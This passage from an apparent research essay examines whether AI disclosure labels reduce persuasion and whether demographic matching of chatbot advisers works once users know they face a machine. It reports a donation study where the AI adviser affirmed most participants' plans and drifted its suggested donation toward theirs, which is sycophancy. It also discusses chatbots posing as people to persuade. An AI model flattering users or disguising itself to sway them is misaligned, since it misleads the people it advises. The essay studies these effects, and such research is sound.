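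The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Those labelled as AI persuaded people 1.04 points less than those labelled as human, with a confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Messages labelled as AI and messages with no label differed by only 0.11 points. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief can't explain much of the result. However, the interval is consistent with human-labelled messages persuading people by almost 3 points more than AI-labelled ones, or 30% of the average effect.

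Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.13 points. Gallegos and colleagues tested five participant characteristics, and the age result was barely significant after correction (p = 0.044). If it holds up, an honest label would reduce an AI adviser's persuasiveness more among older people, such as those overdue for cancer screening.

Both labels described the author as an expert, so claimed expertise was held constant. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) varied it. People discussed a false or unsupported political belief with GPT-4o after being told they were talking with ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Believing that the source was a human expert made them change their minds more, but believing that it was ChatGPT did not. The advantage could come from the label "human" or the label "expert". Expertise also increased influence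 more than similarity did in the music shop study, so the second explanation is at least as plausible.

PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that, in an experiment with 955 participants, GPT-4o also reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories and other doubtful ideas whether or not they recognised it as an AI. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* infers from a similar finding that compelling messages matter most. This inference is reasonable because if people change their minds by about the same amount whoever they think is speaking, the arguments probably account for most of the change.

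The inference is safest for impersonal, factual arguments. Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o rely on evidence and expert endorsement, and they expect a label to reduce persuasion more when a message sounds personal, as a matched adviser's messages are likely to. If a chatbot tells a Black woman that it too put off its cancer test out of fear, its argument depends on having had that experience, and disclosure reveals that it hasn't. Facts about how the test works are just as useful to her when she knows a machine supplied them.

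### Human advisers whom people took for machines

In the donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the researchers truthfully told participants whether their adviser was ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. The decision was how to split a £97 lottery prize between the winner and a malaria charity, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's choice.

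| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| Trustworthiness, on a 7-point scale | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the participant's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average donation suggested, if the adviser named one | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |
| Participants who believed they had the adviser they were told they had | 100% | 64% | – |

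People trusted the AI 0.92 standard deviations more than the human advisers. Donations did not differ significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The published intervals imply that people with an AI adviser could have given between about £8 less and £3 more than those with a human one.

The human and AI advisers suggested nearly identical amounts on average, which shows how far the model adapted to participants. When the researchers asked the model directly for a decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.

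A model's opinions can therefore move closer to a user's without the model claiming any demographic trait. Users may rate the model more highly as a result, but the shift also limits how much its advice can change their decisions. If a user plans to donate £20 and the model's advice drifts from £97 to £25, following that advice completely raises her donation by only £5.

More than a third of the people with a human adviser didn't believe their adviser was human, even though the researchers had promised that the study involved no deception. The donation results were the same when the researchers looked only at people who believed the truth about their adviser. But these doubts are a problem for any chatbot that poses as a person, because users may now suspect even real people of being software, a suspicion that Munger's subjects seldom voiced in 2015.

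### Crossing disclosure with matching

Labelling the adviser as a machine can have no effect on persuasion on average and still remove the whole benefit of matching the user's demographic traits. The made-up attitude shifts below, in points towards the adviser's position, show how.

| What users believe | Adviser shares their trait | Adviser doesn't share it |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser is human | 12 | 8 |
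| The adviser is an AI | 10 | 10 |

Matching adds 4 points when users believe the adviser is human (12 − 8) and none when they know it is an AI (10 − 10), so disclosure reduces the effect of matching by 4 points. A study that compared only the labels would miss this because both rows average 10.

Chen et al. and Gallegos et al. compared only the row averages, because they didn't vary whether the source shared the participant's traits. Their results would look the same whether matching added 4 points in both rows, as the computers-as-social-actors account suggests, or nothing in either. Experiments with partisan chatbots vary the group a chatbot claims to belong to, but not whether users think it is human.

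Two older experiments with virtual agents came closer. Nass, Isbister and Eun-Ju Lee studied ethnicity, and Zanbaka and colleagues studied gender. Both experiments suggest that a demographic trait has a similar effect whether the source is a human or a machine, but their results differ on whether a match helps, and only Zanbaka and colleagues measured attitude change. No one appears to have published a large experiment of this kind with a language model.

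A study of gender matching would need eight groups: men and women, each with a male or female adviser, presented as either a human or an AI. Every group would have to receive the same advice. Two more groups, men and women whose AI adviser had no gender, would show whether a match increases persuasion or a mismatch reduces it.

Researchers should ask participants at the end what they thought the adviser was, but keep those who doubted the label in the main analysis. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who disbelieved the label, the estimated disadvantage of the AI label grew from 1.04 to 1.82 points. The exclusion removed 74 people from the human-label group but only 29 from the AI-label group. People who doubt that a human wrote a message may also be harder to persuade, so removing them could make the human label look more effective than it is.

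The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose that matching adds 0.08 SD when users believe the adviser is human, in line with the earlier estimate based on liking, and nothing when they know it is an AI. A study would need about 4,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.08 SD effect alone, and about 19,600 for the same chance of detecting that disclosure removes it, because the researchers have to estimate two matching effects and compare them. The larger sample is nearly four times the number Chen and colleagues recruited, but about a quarter of the number in the personalisation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

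The experiment could avoid the kind of deception used on Reddit by having participants agree beforehand to talk with an adviser that might be a person or an AI, then telling them afterwards which it was. Researchers could also make the human label true by having men and women send the prepared advice, although many participants might still not believe it.

### What disclosure rules require

Some rules already limit an AI's ability to pass as a person. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the Act also bans purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, and that OpenAI's usage policies require disclosure when people interact with an automated system. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 proposed labels for AI-generated content.

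A duty to disclose that an adviser is an AI doesn't in itself stop a company from giving it a woman's voice or a Black doctor's face. For a company that complies, the relevant effect is how much demographic matching adds to persuasion when users know the adviser is a machine, and researchers have measured this effect least.
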